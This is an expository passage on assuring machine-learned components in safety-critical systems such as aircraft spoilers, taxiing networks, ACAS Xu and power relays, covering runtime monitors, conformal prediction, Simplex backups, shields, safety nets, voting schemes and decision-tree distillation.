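Investigators can sometimes identify the criterion a learned model uses. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) used heatmaps to examine an image classifier that recognised horses. The heatmaps highlighted a source tag in the corner of many pictures, which often accompanied horses in the training data. When the researchers removed the tag, the classifier stopped reporting a horse. When they added it to a picture of a car, the classifier reported a horse. The researchers had named a criterion in plain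 words and confirmed it by experiment, which is close to what the RAF board achieved. A developer could then remove the tags from the training data.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested methods for explaining a network's output. They replaced the network's trained parameters with random ones and found that some popular methods produced much the same heatmaps as before. A heatmap that stays the same after everything the network learned has been erased cannot show what criterion the network uses. An investigator should therefore treat a heatmap as a suggestion, change the suspected feature in the recorded inputs, and check whether the action changes too.

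Newer methods trace the internal steps of a computation instead of only marking its inputs. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) mapped how features inside one of Anthropic's language models combined to produce particular answers, and tested the maps by suppressing or activating those features. They reported satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A trigger's network may be thousands of times smaller, which should make the work easier, but its inputs may be harder to describe, because people often have no word for a pattern across 300 samples of a waveform, as they do for a source tag.

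Suppose investigators find that the spoiler network raised the panels in flight because a particular vibration in the landing gear resembled a touchdown. They can confirm this by filtering the vibration out of the recording and running the network again. This identifies a cause of that false trip, but it does not show whether the network mistakes other signals for a touchdown, or how strong the vibration must be to cause a trip at each speed and weight. As with the imagined Patriot classifier, correcting the network would require retraining it and then gathering the evidence for it again.

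## Runtime monitors: checking whether a learned component can be trusted at the moment

A runtime monitor is a separate check that runs alongside the learned component while the system is operating and raises an alarm when the component's current answer looks unreliable. The system can then ignore the answer or switch to a backup controller. Tests and proofs, by contrast, evaluate a network before it goes into service, and an investigation explains a failure after it happens.

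Regulators want runtime checks because the generalisation bound that EASA asks for applies only while new inputs resemble earlier ones, so something has to detect when they no longer do. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a report by EASA and the avionics company Daedalean, calls this check on the inputs "an essential prerequisite" for guaranteeing performance on unseen data.

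### Range checks

The simplest monitor compares sensor readings with the limits of the operational design domain. Engineers set a minimum and a maximum for each condition, and the monitor raises an alarm if any reading falls outside its range. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, built one for a network that finds the runway in camera images during landing. It has six ranges, including a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles from the runway and a roll of no more than 10 degrees to either side.

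A range check is a written rule, so it fits the existing approval procedure. An engineer can trace each limit to the document that defines the domain. Checking six ranges takes twelve comparisons, and thirteen tests could satisfy MC/DC for them.

The check is limited to what the sensors measure. Dario and colleagues' monitor received the aircraft's position and attitude but no weather data, so an image full of fog would pass. A range check also misses unusual combinations. If the spoiler network's recordings included strong crosswinds and heavy aircraft but never both at once, the check would still accept the combination because each reading would be within its limits.

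### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

Another kind of monitor compares each new input with the training data. In a distance-based detector, engineers turn every training input into a short list of numbers, such as the brightness of an image or the values inside one of the network's layers. The detector does the same with the new input and measures how far it lies from its nearest neighbours in the training set. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the detector raises an alarm. Engineers might set the threshold so that 1% of familiar inputs held back from training would trigger the alarm.

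A density-based detector instead fits a probability distribution to the training inputs and raises an alarm when a new input falls where that distribution has very low density. Dario and colleagues used four properties of each image: brightness, saturation, the amount of edges, and entropy, which measures how varied the pixels are.

A network can handle an unfamiliar input safely. In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to balance a pole on a moving cart, then changed the gravity and the pole's length and mass. In many of the altered simulations, the network kept the pole upright even though the motion was very unlike the training data. Networks also sometimes fail on inputs that closely resemble their training examples.

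In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues examined whether any training procedure could reliably produce a good detector. They call detection learnable if, as the number of familiar examples grows, the detector's expected error approaches the lowest that its type of model can achieve. This must hold for every kind of unfamiliar input under consideration, however common it is. They proved that detection is not learnable in general, because the training data contain no unfamiliar inputs.

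One obstacle for runtime monitors is that familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap. Suppose a starting motor and a new type of fault can produce the same waveform, and the training data include only the motor. The best detector accepts the waveform if the fault is rare in service and flags it if the fault is common. The training data are the same in both cases, so no procedure that relies on them alone can choose correctly in both.

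Fang and colleagues also proved that detection can be unlearnable even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap. Roughly, a finite training set leaves gaps between its examples, and unfamiliar inputs may lie in those gaps, arbitrarily close to familiar ones.

Their positive results depend on ruling this out. If unfamiliar inputs always stay at least a fixed distance from familiar ones, and the inputs are bounded, a nearest-neighbour detector can succeed once its examples fill the familiar region densely enough. A camera with a covered lens might be such a case.

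Detection is also learnable without overlap if the number of possible inputs is finite and the network is large enough. Digital sensors formally meet the first condition, but 100 readings of 12 bits each allow about 10^361 different waveforms. The theorem would be more useful for a system with five inputs rounded to a coarse grid.

A particular detector may still catch a particular danger, but developers cannot expect one detector to work everywhere. They should name the changes each detector is meant to catch and test it on those.

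### Ensembles and conformal prediction

Some monitors estimate how uncertain the network's answer is. One kind uses an ensemble, a group of networks trained on the same data from different random starting values. The monitor runs all of them on each input and raises an alarm if their answers differ too much. It would raise no alarm if five spoiler networks gave scores between 0.91 and 0.95, but it would if their scores ranged from 0.2 to 0.9. However, networks trained on the same recordings can all make the same mistake, and the monitor would then miss it.

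Conformal prediction turns almost any measure of suspicion into a threshold with a stated error rate. Suppose engineers want no more than 1% of sound landings to set off an alarm:

1. They collect n landings that the network handled correctly and that played no part in training.
2. They compute the monitor's score throughout each landing and keep the highest value.
3. They sort these values and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up, where δ is the permitted false-alarm rate. With 999 landings and a δ of 1%, it is the 990th.
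4. In service, the monitor raises an alarm whenever its score exceeds this threshold, q.

The guarantee for the highest score s on a new sound landing is

P(s ≤ q) ≥ 1 − δ

If the new landing comes from the same source as the other 999, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. Only ten of those places lie above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%. This bound holds regardless of how the network works or how the scores are distributed.

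The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that the calibration landings and the new one would be equally likely in any order. Like EASA's bound on generalisation, it therefore no longer holds when conditions shift, which is when a monitor is most needed. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) limits its bound on false alarms to cases with no shift for this reason.

A bound on false alarms also doesn't limit missed failures, since a monitor that never raises an alarm would satisfy it. To bound missed failures, engineers must calibrate on examples of failure. Either bound requires a lot of data when the rate is strict, and a δ of one in a million takes at least 999,999 calibration cases.

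Lin and colleagues use an adaptive version that tolerates shifts. The monitor predicts a range for a future quantity, such as a car's distance from an obstacle, and updates its permitted error rate after each step:

δ_next = δ_now + γ(δ − e)

Here δ is the target proportion of misses, γ sets the size of the adjustment, and e is 1 for a miss (the true value fell outside the predicted range) and 0 otherwise. The ranges widen after a miss. Over a long run, the proportion of misses approaches δ no matter how the inputs change.

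The guarantee is slow to take effect. With a starting rate of 0.05 and a γ of 0.01, the average miss rate is certain to be within one percentage point of the target only after 9,600 steps. The misses could all come just after a shift, when they matter most. The monitor also needs the true value after each prediction. A car's computer can measure its distance from an obstacle a second later, but after a relay cuts off a line, there may never be proof that the line had a fault.

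### Cross-checks

A cross-check compares the network's answer with another sensor's reading or a physical law. For example, a differential relay could check a learned relay's report of a fault inside a transformer.

Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, adapted a method that satellite-navigation receivers use to detect faulty signals. Their network predicts where known points on the runway, such as its corners, appear in a camera image, and attaches an uncertainty to each coordinate. The monitor then takes four steps:

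1. It calculates the aircraft position and orientation that best fit the predicted points.
2. It works out where the real points should appear in an image taken from there.
3. It measures the gaps between the two sets of points, in units of the stated uncertainties.
4. It rejects the prediction if the combined gap is too large to be ordinary noise.

Four corners provide eight coordinates, and position and orientation have six unknowns, so two coordinates are left over for the check. If the errors are normally distributed, the sum of the squared gaps should exceed 9.2 only 1% of the time.

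A single misplaced corner will usually fail this check because the four points no longer fit the runway's shape. But if the network shifts all four corners by the same amount, the result resembles the view from an aircraft pointing in a slightly different direction, so it passes. A gyroscope could expose that error. The check also relies on the network's own uncertainties, so a bad prediction would look acceptable if the network overstated them.

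### How the monitors performed

Dario and colleagues tested three monitors for a network that locates runways, using 2,212 synthetic images of 79 new runways. The monitors were a range check, a detector of unfamiliar images, and a check on the network's internal values, which raised an alarm when values just before the output lay outside the limits seen in correct detections. The network made an error on 20.2% of the images, by a strict standard for locating the runway. The percentages below are derived from their results.

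| Monitor | Errors caught | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Range check | 23% | 20% |
| Unfamiliar images | 20% | 19% |
| Internal values | 20% | 8% |
| All three | 48% | 39% |

Rejecting one image in five at random would catch about 20% of errors and reject 20% of correct answers. The first two monitors did hardly better on these images. The range check's result is partly by design, since it is supposed to reject an aircraft outside the approved limits even if the network is right. Dario and colleagues concluded that the monitors rejected too much for use in safety-critical systems.

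The detector of unfamiliar images was more useful when the researchers degraded the images. With the strongest noise, the network failed on 82% of images and the detector rejected all of them. The monitor of internal values caught only 6% of these errors, perhaps because the noise had disturbed those values too. With the mildest noise, the network was right on 68% of images, but the detector still rejected nearly every image.

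TaxiNet, an experimental network from Boeing, uses images to estimate an aircraft's heading and its distance from the centre line of a taxiway. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) added a guard that rejects an image when the network's internal values match patterns associated with large errors. The guard passed 82.1% of 11,108 images. The network sorted headings into three classes with 76% accuracy on the images that passed, compared with 70% on the full set. Their counts imply that the guard rejected 34% of the images with heading errors and 11% of those classified correctly.

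After a rejection, the system takes another picture. The researchers' model gives every picture the same 82.1% chance of passing, so three rejections in a row would occur only 0.6% of the time. But low sun that spoils one picture will probably spoil the next, which would make three rejections in a row more common than the model predicts.

In *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024) trained a second network to monitor a version of TaxiNet in a flight simulator. They calculated the positions from which TaxiNet would steer the aircraft off the runway within ten seconds and labelled the images seen from those positions as failures. They trained the monitor on 240,000 morning and night images from three airports and tested it on 120,000 evening images from the same airports and two new ones.

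The monitor's threshold was set by conformal prediction on examples of failure and was meant to catch at least 99.5% of failures. In the new conditions it caught an average of 99.2%. At Newark in clear weather it caught 98.1%, so it missed almost four times as many failures as the target allowed. At San Francisco it caught 99.9%, but it raised false alarms on about 28% of all the clear-weather images there. Recalibrating with images from the test conditions raised the average detection rate to 99.5% but also produced more false alarms.

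An ensemble of five TaxiNets did badly in the same study. The networks agreed on wrong answers in some positions and disagreed in others that were safe.

A high detection rate can also result from how a test is set up. In *EgoOddball*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) re-examined the robot monitor introduced in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025). In one task, where a robot pushes a T-shaped block into place, the monitor caught 98.3% of the failed runs but also flagged 55.9% of the successful ones.

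Li and colleagues then tested a timer that used no sensor data and raised an alarm when a run had lasted unusually long. It caught every failure and flagged only 5.9% of successes, because successful runs ended early and failed ones continued to the time limit. On four of five tasks, the timer matched or beat the monitor on the average of two rates, the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged.

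The clock's alarms came late. Judging by scores that give more credit to early alarms, its average detection in the block-pushing task came about nine-tenths of the way through the longest run, compared with about a third for the monitor. The clock was never significantly better than the monitor on those scores. But an early alarm is useful only if it separates good runs from bad ones, and the monitor did this no better than chance among block-pushing runs still in progress at the quarter, half and three-quarter marks. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) notes that a detector can achieve a short delay by flagging every run immediately.

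### Why most alarms may be false

These tests contained many failures, but unfamiliar inputs may be rare in service. As with Patriot's engagements, the rarer the real cases, the larger the share of mistakes. If π is the proportion of inputs outside the domain, d the proportion of those that the monitor catches and f the proportion of other inputs that it wrongly flags, the share of alarms that are right is

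πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

Suppose one input in 10,000 is outside the domain, and the monitor catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In a million inputs, it catches 95 of the 100 outside the domain and wrongly flags 9,999 of the 999,900 inside it. Only about 0.9% of its 10,094 alarms are correct.

*Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018) reported a much better figure for a monitor on a traffic-sign test, where 54.54% of alarms coincided with a misclassification. The monitor raised alarms on 4.58% of the images, so at least 2.5% of all images were misclassified, which is 250 times the rate of unfamiliar inputs in the example above.

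For half the alarms in that example to be correct, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one input in 10,500. Catching more unfamiliar inputs would barely help, because even if the monitor caught all of them, only 1% of its alarms would be correct at the same false-alarm rate.

Engineers could require three alarms in a row. If the monitor's errors were independent, the false-alarm rate would fall to one in a million and the detection rate to 86%, and about 99% of alarms would be correct. A relay's readings overlap, so the gain would be smaller.

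The harm from false alarms depends on what happens after each alarm. A hundred false alarms for each real one may be tolerable if the system only switches to a slightly slower written rule. At that rate, a person who has to check every alarm, as Patriot's crews were expected to check its classifications, will soon have good reason to ignore the alarms.

### The time available to a relay

A monitor must also finish before the action it is supposed to prevent. Chakraborty and colleagues' monitor and backup slowed the control loop from 33 to 25 cycles a second, adding about 10 milliseconds to each cycle. The industrial relays in the laboratory comparison described earlier took 21 to 25 milliseconds to trip, so an extra 10 milliseconds would lengthen the trip time by at least 40%. Waiting for three alarms in a row, with a new reading every 5 milliseconds, would add another 10. The same delays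 would matter much less for the spoilers, which have 200 milliseconds to respond.

The TaxiNet monitor analyses whole images, so a monitor for a small relay network could be far quicker. A range check needs only a few comparisons. An ensemble multiplies the computing time unless its networks run in parallel on separate processors. Engineers can also run a monitor alongside the network, which adds no delay if the monitor finishes first. If it finishes after the breaker has started to open, its alarm comes too late to keep the line connected.

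### Certifying the monitor

The case for monitors is that an authority can examine a small checker thoroughly even if it cannot examine the large network. Schweiger, Annighoefer and colleagues, in *Classification for Avionics Capabilities Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, cite a study that recommended certified checks with backup controllers for learned components in aircraft. The recommendation applies only if traditional algorithms exist for the problem and can reliably judge the learned component's behaviour.

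This is possible when checking an answer is easier than finding it. Finding a runway's four corners in an image may take a network, but ordinary geometry can test whether those corners fit a runway. The spoiler team, however, has no algorithm for the moment of touchdown to check the network against.

Without such an algorithm, developers often use a learned monitor, which needs much the same evidence as the network: representative recordings, a bound on its errors and proof that the installed copy matches the trained one. For example, Chakraborty and colleagues' monitor predicted failures poorly on a test runway with yellow lines that confused TaxiNet, because no runway in the monitor's training data had yellow lines. A second learned monitor added to check the first would need the same kind of evidence.

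The objection is weaker for simple detectors. Dario and colleagues set upper and lower limits on four image properties. A reviewer can read these limits and a tester can cover them, even though they were derived from data. An authority could certify that the program applies the limits correctly. It would still need evidence that crossing them is meaningfully related to the network's errors, and on ordinary runway images that relationship was very weak.

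A monitor can have a less demanding target than the whole system. Suppose the spoiler network would wrongly raise the panels once in 100,000 flight hours, and a monitor misses 1% of those errors. Uncaught errors would then occur once in 10 million hours. To support the 1% figure, the monitor would have to catch all of 299 examples of the error, as in the defibrillator's acceptance test. Meeting the limit of one in a billion hours would require a miss rate of one in 10,000, which would take nearly 30,000 examples to support.

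The manufacturer would have to create most of these examples in simulation, since 299 real ones would take about 30 million flight hours to appear. The examples must also be errors the network itself makes, not just strange inputs. A monitor that caught 48% of errors, as the combination in the runway test did, would reduce the rate of uncaught errors only from one in 100,000 flight hours to about one in 192,000.

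A low average miss rate may also hide a shared weakness. If the spoiler network and its monitor learned from the same recordings, and those contain no crosswind landings, both may fail during the same crosswind landing. A cross-check against another sensor, such as the radio altimeter, is less vulnerable because gaps in the training data do not affect the sensor's reading.

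## Designs that combine rules with a learned component

An alarm from a runtime monitor is useful only if the system can then do something safer than follow the network. Engineers can arrange this in several ways, which differ in how much control the learned component has and what a regulator has to certify.

| Design | Role of the learned part | What still needs strong evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Simplex | Controls the system until a rule switches to a backup | The switching rule, the backup and their sensors |
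| Shield | Proposes actions, which a filter may block | The filter and its model of what is dangerous |
| Bounded settings | Adjusts a written rule's settings within fixed limits | The rule and the limits |
| Vote or veto | Adds to a written rule's trips or cancels them | The rule, and the learned part's errors in one direction |
| Distillation | Supplies examples for a small decision tree, then stays out of the product | The tree |

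### Switching to a verified backup

In the Simplex architecture, a high-performance controller, which may be a neural network, runs the system until a monitor hands control to a simpler backup. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed it for trying out new controllers on safety-critical systems and for updating control software on running systems. The backup doesn't have to match the main controller's abilities. In a car, for example, it might only brake in its lane. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this arrangement as separating capability from authority.

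The safety proof depends on the recoverable region, R, which contains every state from which the backup can keep the system safe from then on. The monitor runs a check every T seconds and leaves the network in charge only if

Reach(x, T) ⊆ R

Here x is the current state, and Reach(x, T) contains every state the system could enter before the next check, whatever the network commands. The safety argument therefore does not depend on what the network has learned. If the system starts inside R and passes the check, it will still be inside R at the next check. If it fails the check, it is still inside R at that moment, so the backup can take over safely.

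Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. The monitor checks every 0.1 seconds, the network could accelerate by up to 2 m/s² in between, and the backup brakes at 5 m/s². With v for speed, a for acceleration and b for braking, the gap the car needs is

d = vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2b)

The car could cover 2.01 metres and reach 20.2 m/s before the next check. It would then need another 40.8 metres to stop, so the switch must come at about 43 metres.

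The proof holds only if the car can brake as hard as the proof assumes. If a wet road limits braking to 3 m/s², a car that switches at the last permitted moment could hit the obstacle at almost 13 m/s. The engineer could assume 3 m/s² at all times, but the car would then switch 70 metres from the obstacle, even on a dry road.

The monitor may also return control to the network once the system is safe and stable, as in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025). Engineers need to set a wider margin for returning control than for taking it away, or control could flip back and forth several times a second.

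With Simplex, retraining the network does not invalidate the safety proof, because the proof covers any command the network could give. The developer has to repeat the proof only if the backup, the switching rule or the vehicle changes. A new version of the network might still drive badly and set off the backup more often.

Aviation has a recognised practice for designs of this kind, published by the standards body ASTM. *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021) sets out how to place run-time assurance around functions that were not developed to traditional aerospace standards. ASTM presents this as an alternative to design-time assurance. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, whose employers included the FAA and Boeing, explained the revision when the standard's title still referred only to unmanned aircraft.

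The practice gives developers an architecture, but they still have to find a backup and establish where it works. An FAA research report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), assessed run-time assurance among other techniques and still called for new standards and certification processes specific to AI.

### Ground collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

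The US Air Force has used a rule-based backup since 2014, although it overrides a human pilot rather than a learned controller. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, compares the aircraft's projected path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it takes over at the last instant and flies the aircraft away from the ground. It is useful when a pilot has passed out or become disoriented.

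The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) credited the system with saving 11 pilots and 10 F-16s, most recently in July 2020. By December 2026 the count had risen to at least 13 airmen and 12 F-16s, according to a Lockheed Martin executive quoted in NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Collisions with the ground had historically caused about half of F-16 losses and three-quarters of pilot deaths. Israel is now fitting the system to its F-16s, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reports that the US Navy will begin fitting it too.

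Even these successes are hard to count. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes three F-22 incidents that the Air Force Safety Center counted as saves, though Lockheed Martin counted only one. In one of the disputed cases, the system sounded an alert and the pilot recovered without further help, so whether it was a save depends on what the pilot would have done without the alert.

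Counting saves also leaves out false trips. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024) proposes a route to certification for light aircraft, based partly on test flights of an experimental version. It reports few nuisance activations in 53 flights totalling 61.3 hours. Even zero in that time would only show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about one per 20 hours.

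LeClair and colleagues also borrow the risk ratio from airliners' collision-avoidance systems. The ratio accounts for both the accidents a backup prevents and those it causes. If 100 aircraft would hit the ground without the system, 20 still do so with it, and it causes one further crash, the ratio is 0.21.

Auto GCAS has an advantage over many triggers because climbing is nearly always safe when the ground is too close. Avoiding another aircraft is harder, since the other pilot may turn the same way. AFRL demonstrated a system for this in flight tests in 2017, but it could not go into service without a suitable data link for coordination between aircraft.

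### Shields

A shield leaves the learned policy in charge but blocks individual actions that could lead to danger. Alshiekh and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, generate one automatically from a written safety rule and a simplified model of the environment. The calculation resembles a game against the worst possible events:

1. Start with every state that satisfies the safety rule.
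2. Remove any state in which every available action might lead outside the set.
3. Repeat until there is nothing left to remove.

The shield then permits an action only if every state that could follow belongs to the remaining set. Suppose a tank has a capacity of 10 litres, and its valve must stay open for three seconds once opened. Up to 2 litres a second can flow in, so opening the valve could add 6 litres. The shield therefore stops the policy from opening the valve when the tank contains more than 4 litres.

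In all of Alshiekh and colleagues' tests, policies with a shield performed at least as well as those without one, and in most cases the shield improved learning. The shield doesn't depend on the details of the learning algorithm, so a developer can keep it when the policy changes. Its main drawback is that it requires an approximate model of which actions are unsafe in which situations. Engineers have such a model for a tank, but not for a waveform that might be an electrical fault.

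*Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (2021) added a final layer to the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. The layer changes a network's output whenever the output breaks a written property. With this layer, all 36 networks that had violated a property satisfied the properties required of them, and their mean accuracy was 100%.

That result is a smaller safety improvement than it appears, because most of the violations concerned a property that ACAS Xu's developers had decided the networks could break. The layer also does not prevent a collision that results from a sequence of individually acceptable turns.

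### ACAS Xu with a table as a safety net

The ACAS Xu networks replaced a lookup table that was too large for the aircraft's computer. In *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021) proposed keeping the networks and storing the table's advisories only where the two might differ. They fixed both aircraft's speeds and divided the remaining situations into 304,000 boxes. Verification programs checked whether, within each box, the table allowed every advisory the network could give. Boxes that failed the check went into a "safety net", an extract of the table. In flight, the system checks the safety net first and uses the network only if the situation is not in it.

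In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) built open-source safety nets for two simplified systems. They ran the trained networks on every situation in the tables and stored every case where a network disagreed with its table.

| System | Situations | Network agrees with table | Size of networks | Size of safety net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal advisories | 2.15 million | 99.65% | 3.22 MiB | 1.54 MiB |
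| Vertical advisories | 36.5 million | 97.77% | 1.44 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

This changes the evidence a developer can offer. EASA asks for a bound on how well a network generalises to new cases, but none of the listed situations is new to the combined system, which gives the table's advisory in all of them. A poor network requires a larger safety net but doesn't make any of those advisories wrong.

Christensen and colleagues' guarantee applies only to the situations listed on their grid, where bearings are about 9 degrees apart. They round each real situation to the nearest listed one, while the original tables interpolate between entries. Damour and colleagues' proofs cover every point in each box, including those between table entries.

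The memory saving is also uncertain. Christensen and colleagues compare their systems with a table of at least 4 GiB, but that figure is for a much fuller version of the logic. At one byte per advisory, plain arrays for their simplified systems would take about 2 and 35 MiB, less than the networks and safety nets together. They propose a more compact format that would reduce the vertical system to about 20 MiB. The method could save more on the complete ACAS Xu logic, for which they estimate about 1.2 billion situations per subsystem, but they have not built that version.

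A learned component may not be necessary. In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) compressed each of the five original tables from 944 MB to less than 3 MB. A binary decision diagram works like a chain of yes-or-no questions in which identical later parts are stored only once. The diagram gives exactly the same advisory as the table in every situation the table lists. They estimate that a network with a safety net would need at least 65 MB per table.

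Five of the original networks had high average agreement with the tables, which hid poor agreement in the situations that mattered most. They matched the tables in 92% to 99% of situations where the aircraft could continue, but in only 57% to 70% of those where it had to turn.

The diagrams store the winning advisory but not the scores behind it, so they cannot handle encounters with several aircraft. The generated program is about 1.5 million lines long, too long to review by reading. Boniol and colleagues instead checked it against every entry in the tables, which is stronger evidence than a review would provide.

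Their work also revealed a weakness in treating the table as the definition of safety. Two of the five tables violate the property that an aircraft should not turn sharply when the vertical separation is large. A safety net that reproduces either table perfectly would reproduce its violations too.

### Learned settings within fixed limits

A network can also adjust the settings of a written rule without deciding when to trip. In an overcurrent relay, it could choose the pickup current and the time multiplier as solar and wind output changes, while the standard formula determines when the relay trips. Engineers would set limits on both settings, and a simple program would enforce them.

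If the network may choose a pickup between 360 and 480 amperes and a time multiplier between 0.05 and 0.2, the relay can never trip at a steady current below 360 amperes. At 4,000 amperes, the fastest combination of settings trips in 0.14 seconds and the slowest in 0.65. Raising either setting always lengthens the delay, so an engineer can find these limits by checking only the lowest and highest pairs of settings, whatever the network's internal workings.

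Because relays have to act in order, letting one take longer to trip also delays the next. With the fixed settings described earlier, the relay nearest the fault tripped in 0.30 seconds and the next one in 0.59. If the nearest relay may now take up to 0.65 seconds, the next one has to wait about 0.95 seconds to keep the same margin. A damaged line would then stay connected longer whenever the nearest relay failed. Narrower limits would reduce this delay but leave the network less room to adapt.

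The relay trials described earlier used networks to detect, classify or locate faults, so they don't show how much a grid would gain from adaptive settings. A trial could measure this by comparing the network with a written schedule that uses one group of settings by day and another by night.

### Votes and vetoes

A written rule and a network can each judge the same event. If both must agree before the system trips, the combination is an AND, and each can veto the other. If either can cause a trip, it is an OR. Let f₁ and f₂ be their false-trip rates and m₁ and m₂ their missed-trip rates. If their errors are independent, the AND gives

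false trips = f₁f₂

missed trips = m₁ + m₂ − m₁m₂

With an OR, the two formulas swap, so the missed-trip rate is m₁m₂ and the false-trip rate is f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂. Suppose the rule trips on 1% of harmless disturbances and misses 4% of faults, while the network trips on 0.5% and misses 2%. The table shows the expected outcomes for 100,000 harmless disturbances and 1,000 faults.

| What causes a trip | False trips | Missed trips |
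|---|---|---|
| Rule alone | 1,000 | 40 |
| Network alone | 500 | 20 |
| Rule AND network | 5 | 59 |
| Rule OR network | 1,495 | 1 |

An AND combination, which trips only if both the rule and the learned component do, suits a trigger whose false trips are disastrous and whose missed trips are tolerable. An OR combination, which trips if either does, suits the opposite case.

Some of the benefit is certain even if the errors are not independent. The AND can never cause more false trips than the part that causes fewer, so there would be at most 500, and it can never miss more than 60 faults. A network that can only veto trips cannot add false trips to those of the written rule. The regulator would still need evidence about the network's mistaken vetoes, but not about what it would do if it could trip the system by itself.

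If the ground spoilers rose only when the written rule and the network agreed, the network could not raise them in flight. But the manufacturer wanted a network because the written rule can be late after a gentle touchdown, and requiring the network's agreement as well can only delay the spoilers further. If either one could raise the spoilers alone, the network could raise them sooner after a gentle touchdown, but any false trip by the network would also raise them.

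A written interlock is a compromise. The panels could rise if the old rule were satisfied, or if four conditions all held: the network detected a touchdown, the crew had armed the system, the radio altimeter read below 5 feet, and the wheels were turning. The network could speed up deployment on the runway, but it could not raise the panels at 50 feet unless the altimeter and the wheel-speed sensors were also wrong.

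### Why independent errors are unlikely

The figure of five false trips in the table assumes that the rule and the network fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption for conventional programs in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two universities worked from the same specification to write 27 versions of a program that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a possible threat.

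Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million test cases. Most versions were very reliable, and six never failed. But in 1,255 cases at least two versions failed together, about ten times as many as expected if failures were independent. In two cases, eight versions failed together. The programmers had worked separately, but they found some of the same parts of the problem difficult.

Variation in difficulty is enough to produce this result. Let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on input x. If two programmers work separately, the chance that both programs fail is

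average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, each program fails on a tenth of those, and neither fails on the rest. Each program then fails once in 1,000 inputs. If their failures were independent, they would fail together once in a million inputs, but here they fail together once in 10,000.

The students' programs were conventional software written from one specification, so the tenfold excess does not carry over to a rule paired with a network. The rule and the network can still fail together, though, because the same cases can be hard for both. Both may struggle to recognise a weak fault on a line supplied by solar plants, and both may receive the same distorted measurement. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that simple redundancy is vulnerable to such correlated faults in learned components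 and favours pairing different kinds of algorithm or sensor. Such pairing should help, but the manufacturer still has to count joint failures in tests instead of multiplying the two error rates.

Adding a third voter doesn't remove the problem. If three detectors each err on 1% of events and their errors are independent, a majority vote would reduce both kinds of error to 0.03%. But if all three are wrong on the same one event in 1,000, the error rate can't fall below 0.1%, however well they do on the others.

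Simplex avoids part of this difficulty because its proof requires the backup to succeed from every state in the recoverable region, so it does not depend on the backup and the network failing at different times. A shared sensor can still defeat it. If the car's radar reports a gap of 60 metres when the true gap is 30, the monitor will switch to the backup too late.

### Distilling a network into a decision tree

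Engineers can also use the network only during development. They run it in many simulated or recorded situations, write down its decision in each, and fit a small decision tree to the results. Only the tree goes into the product, so the regulator can certify the tree as a written rule, and the network needs no approval.

A learned decision tree that applies at most six yes/no tests before each decision has no more than 64 outcomes, so a reviewer can list them all and a tester can cover each one. The reviewer would see, for example, a branch that raised the spoilers with the radio altimeter reading 50 feet. Traceability would also improve, though not completely, because a reviewer could not point to a requirement to explain why training produced a threshold of 0.37 instead of 0.4.

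*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) distilled networks into decision trees for two versions of the video game Pong and for balancing a pole on a cart. The trees performed as well as the networks, and the researchers proved that the tree for a simplified Pong would never lose. These tasks have only a few meaningful inputs, such as the positions and speeds of the ball and the paddle in Pong.

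A decision tree is less promising for a relay's waveform. A tree that compares individual samples might need a separate set of branches for each moment when a fault could begin. With 20 comparisons along each path, it could have more than a million outcomes, too many for a person to read. Engineers could first convert the waveform into a few physical quantities, such as the imbalance between phases, but the network's decisions may depend on patterns that those quantities leave out.

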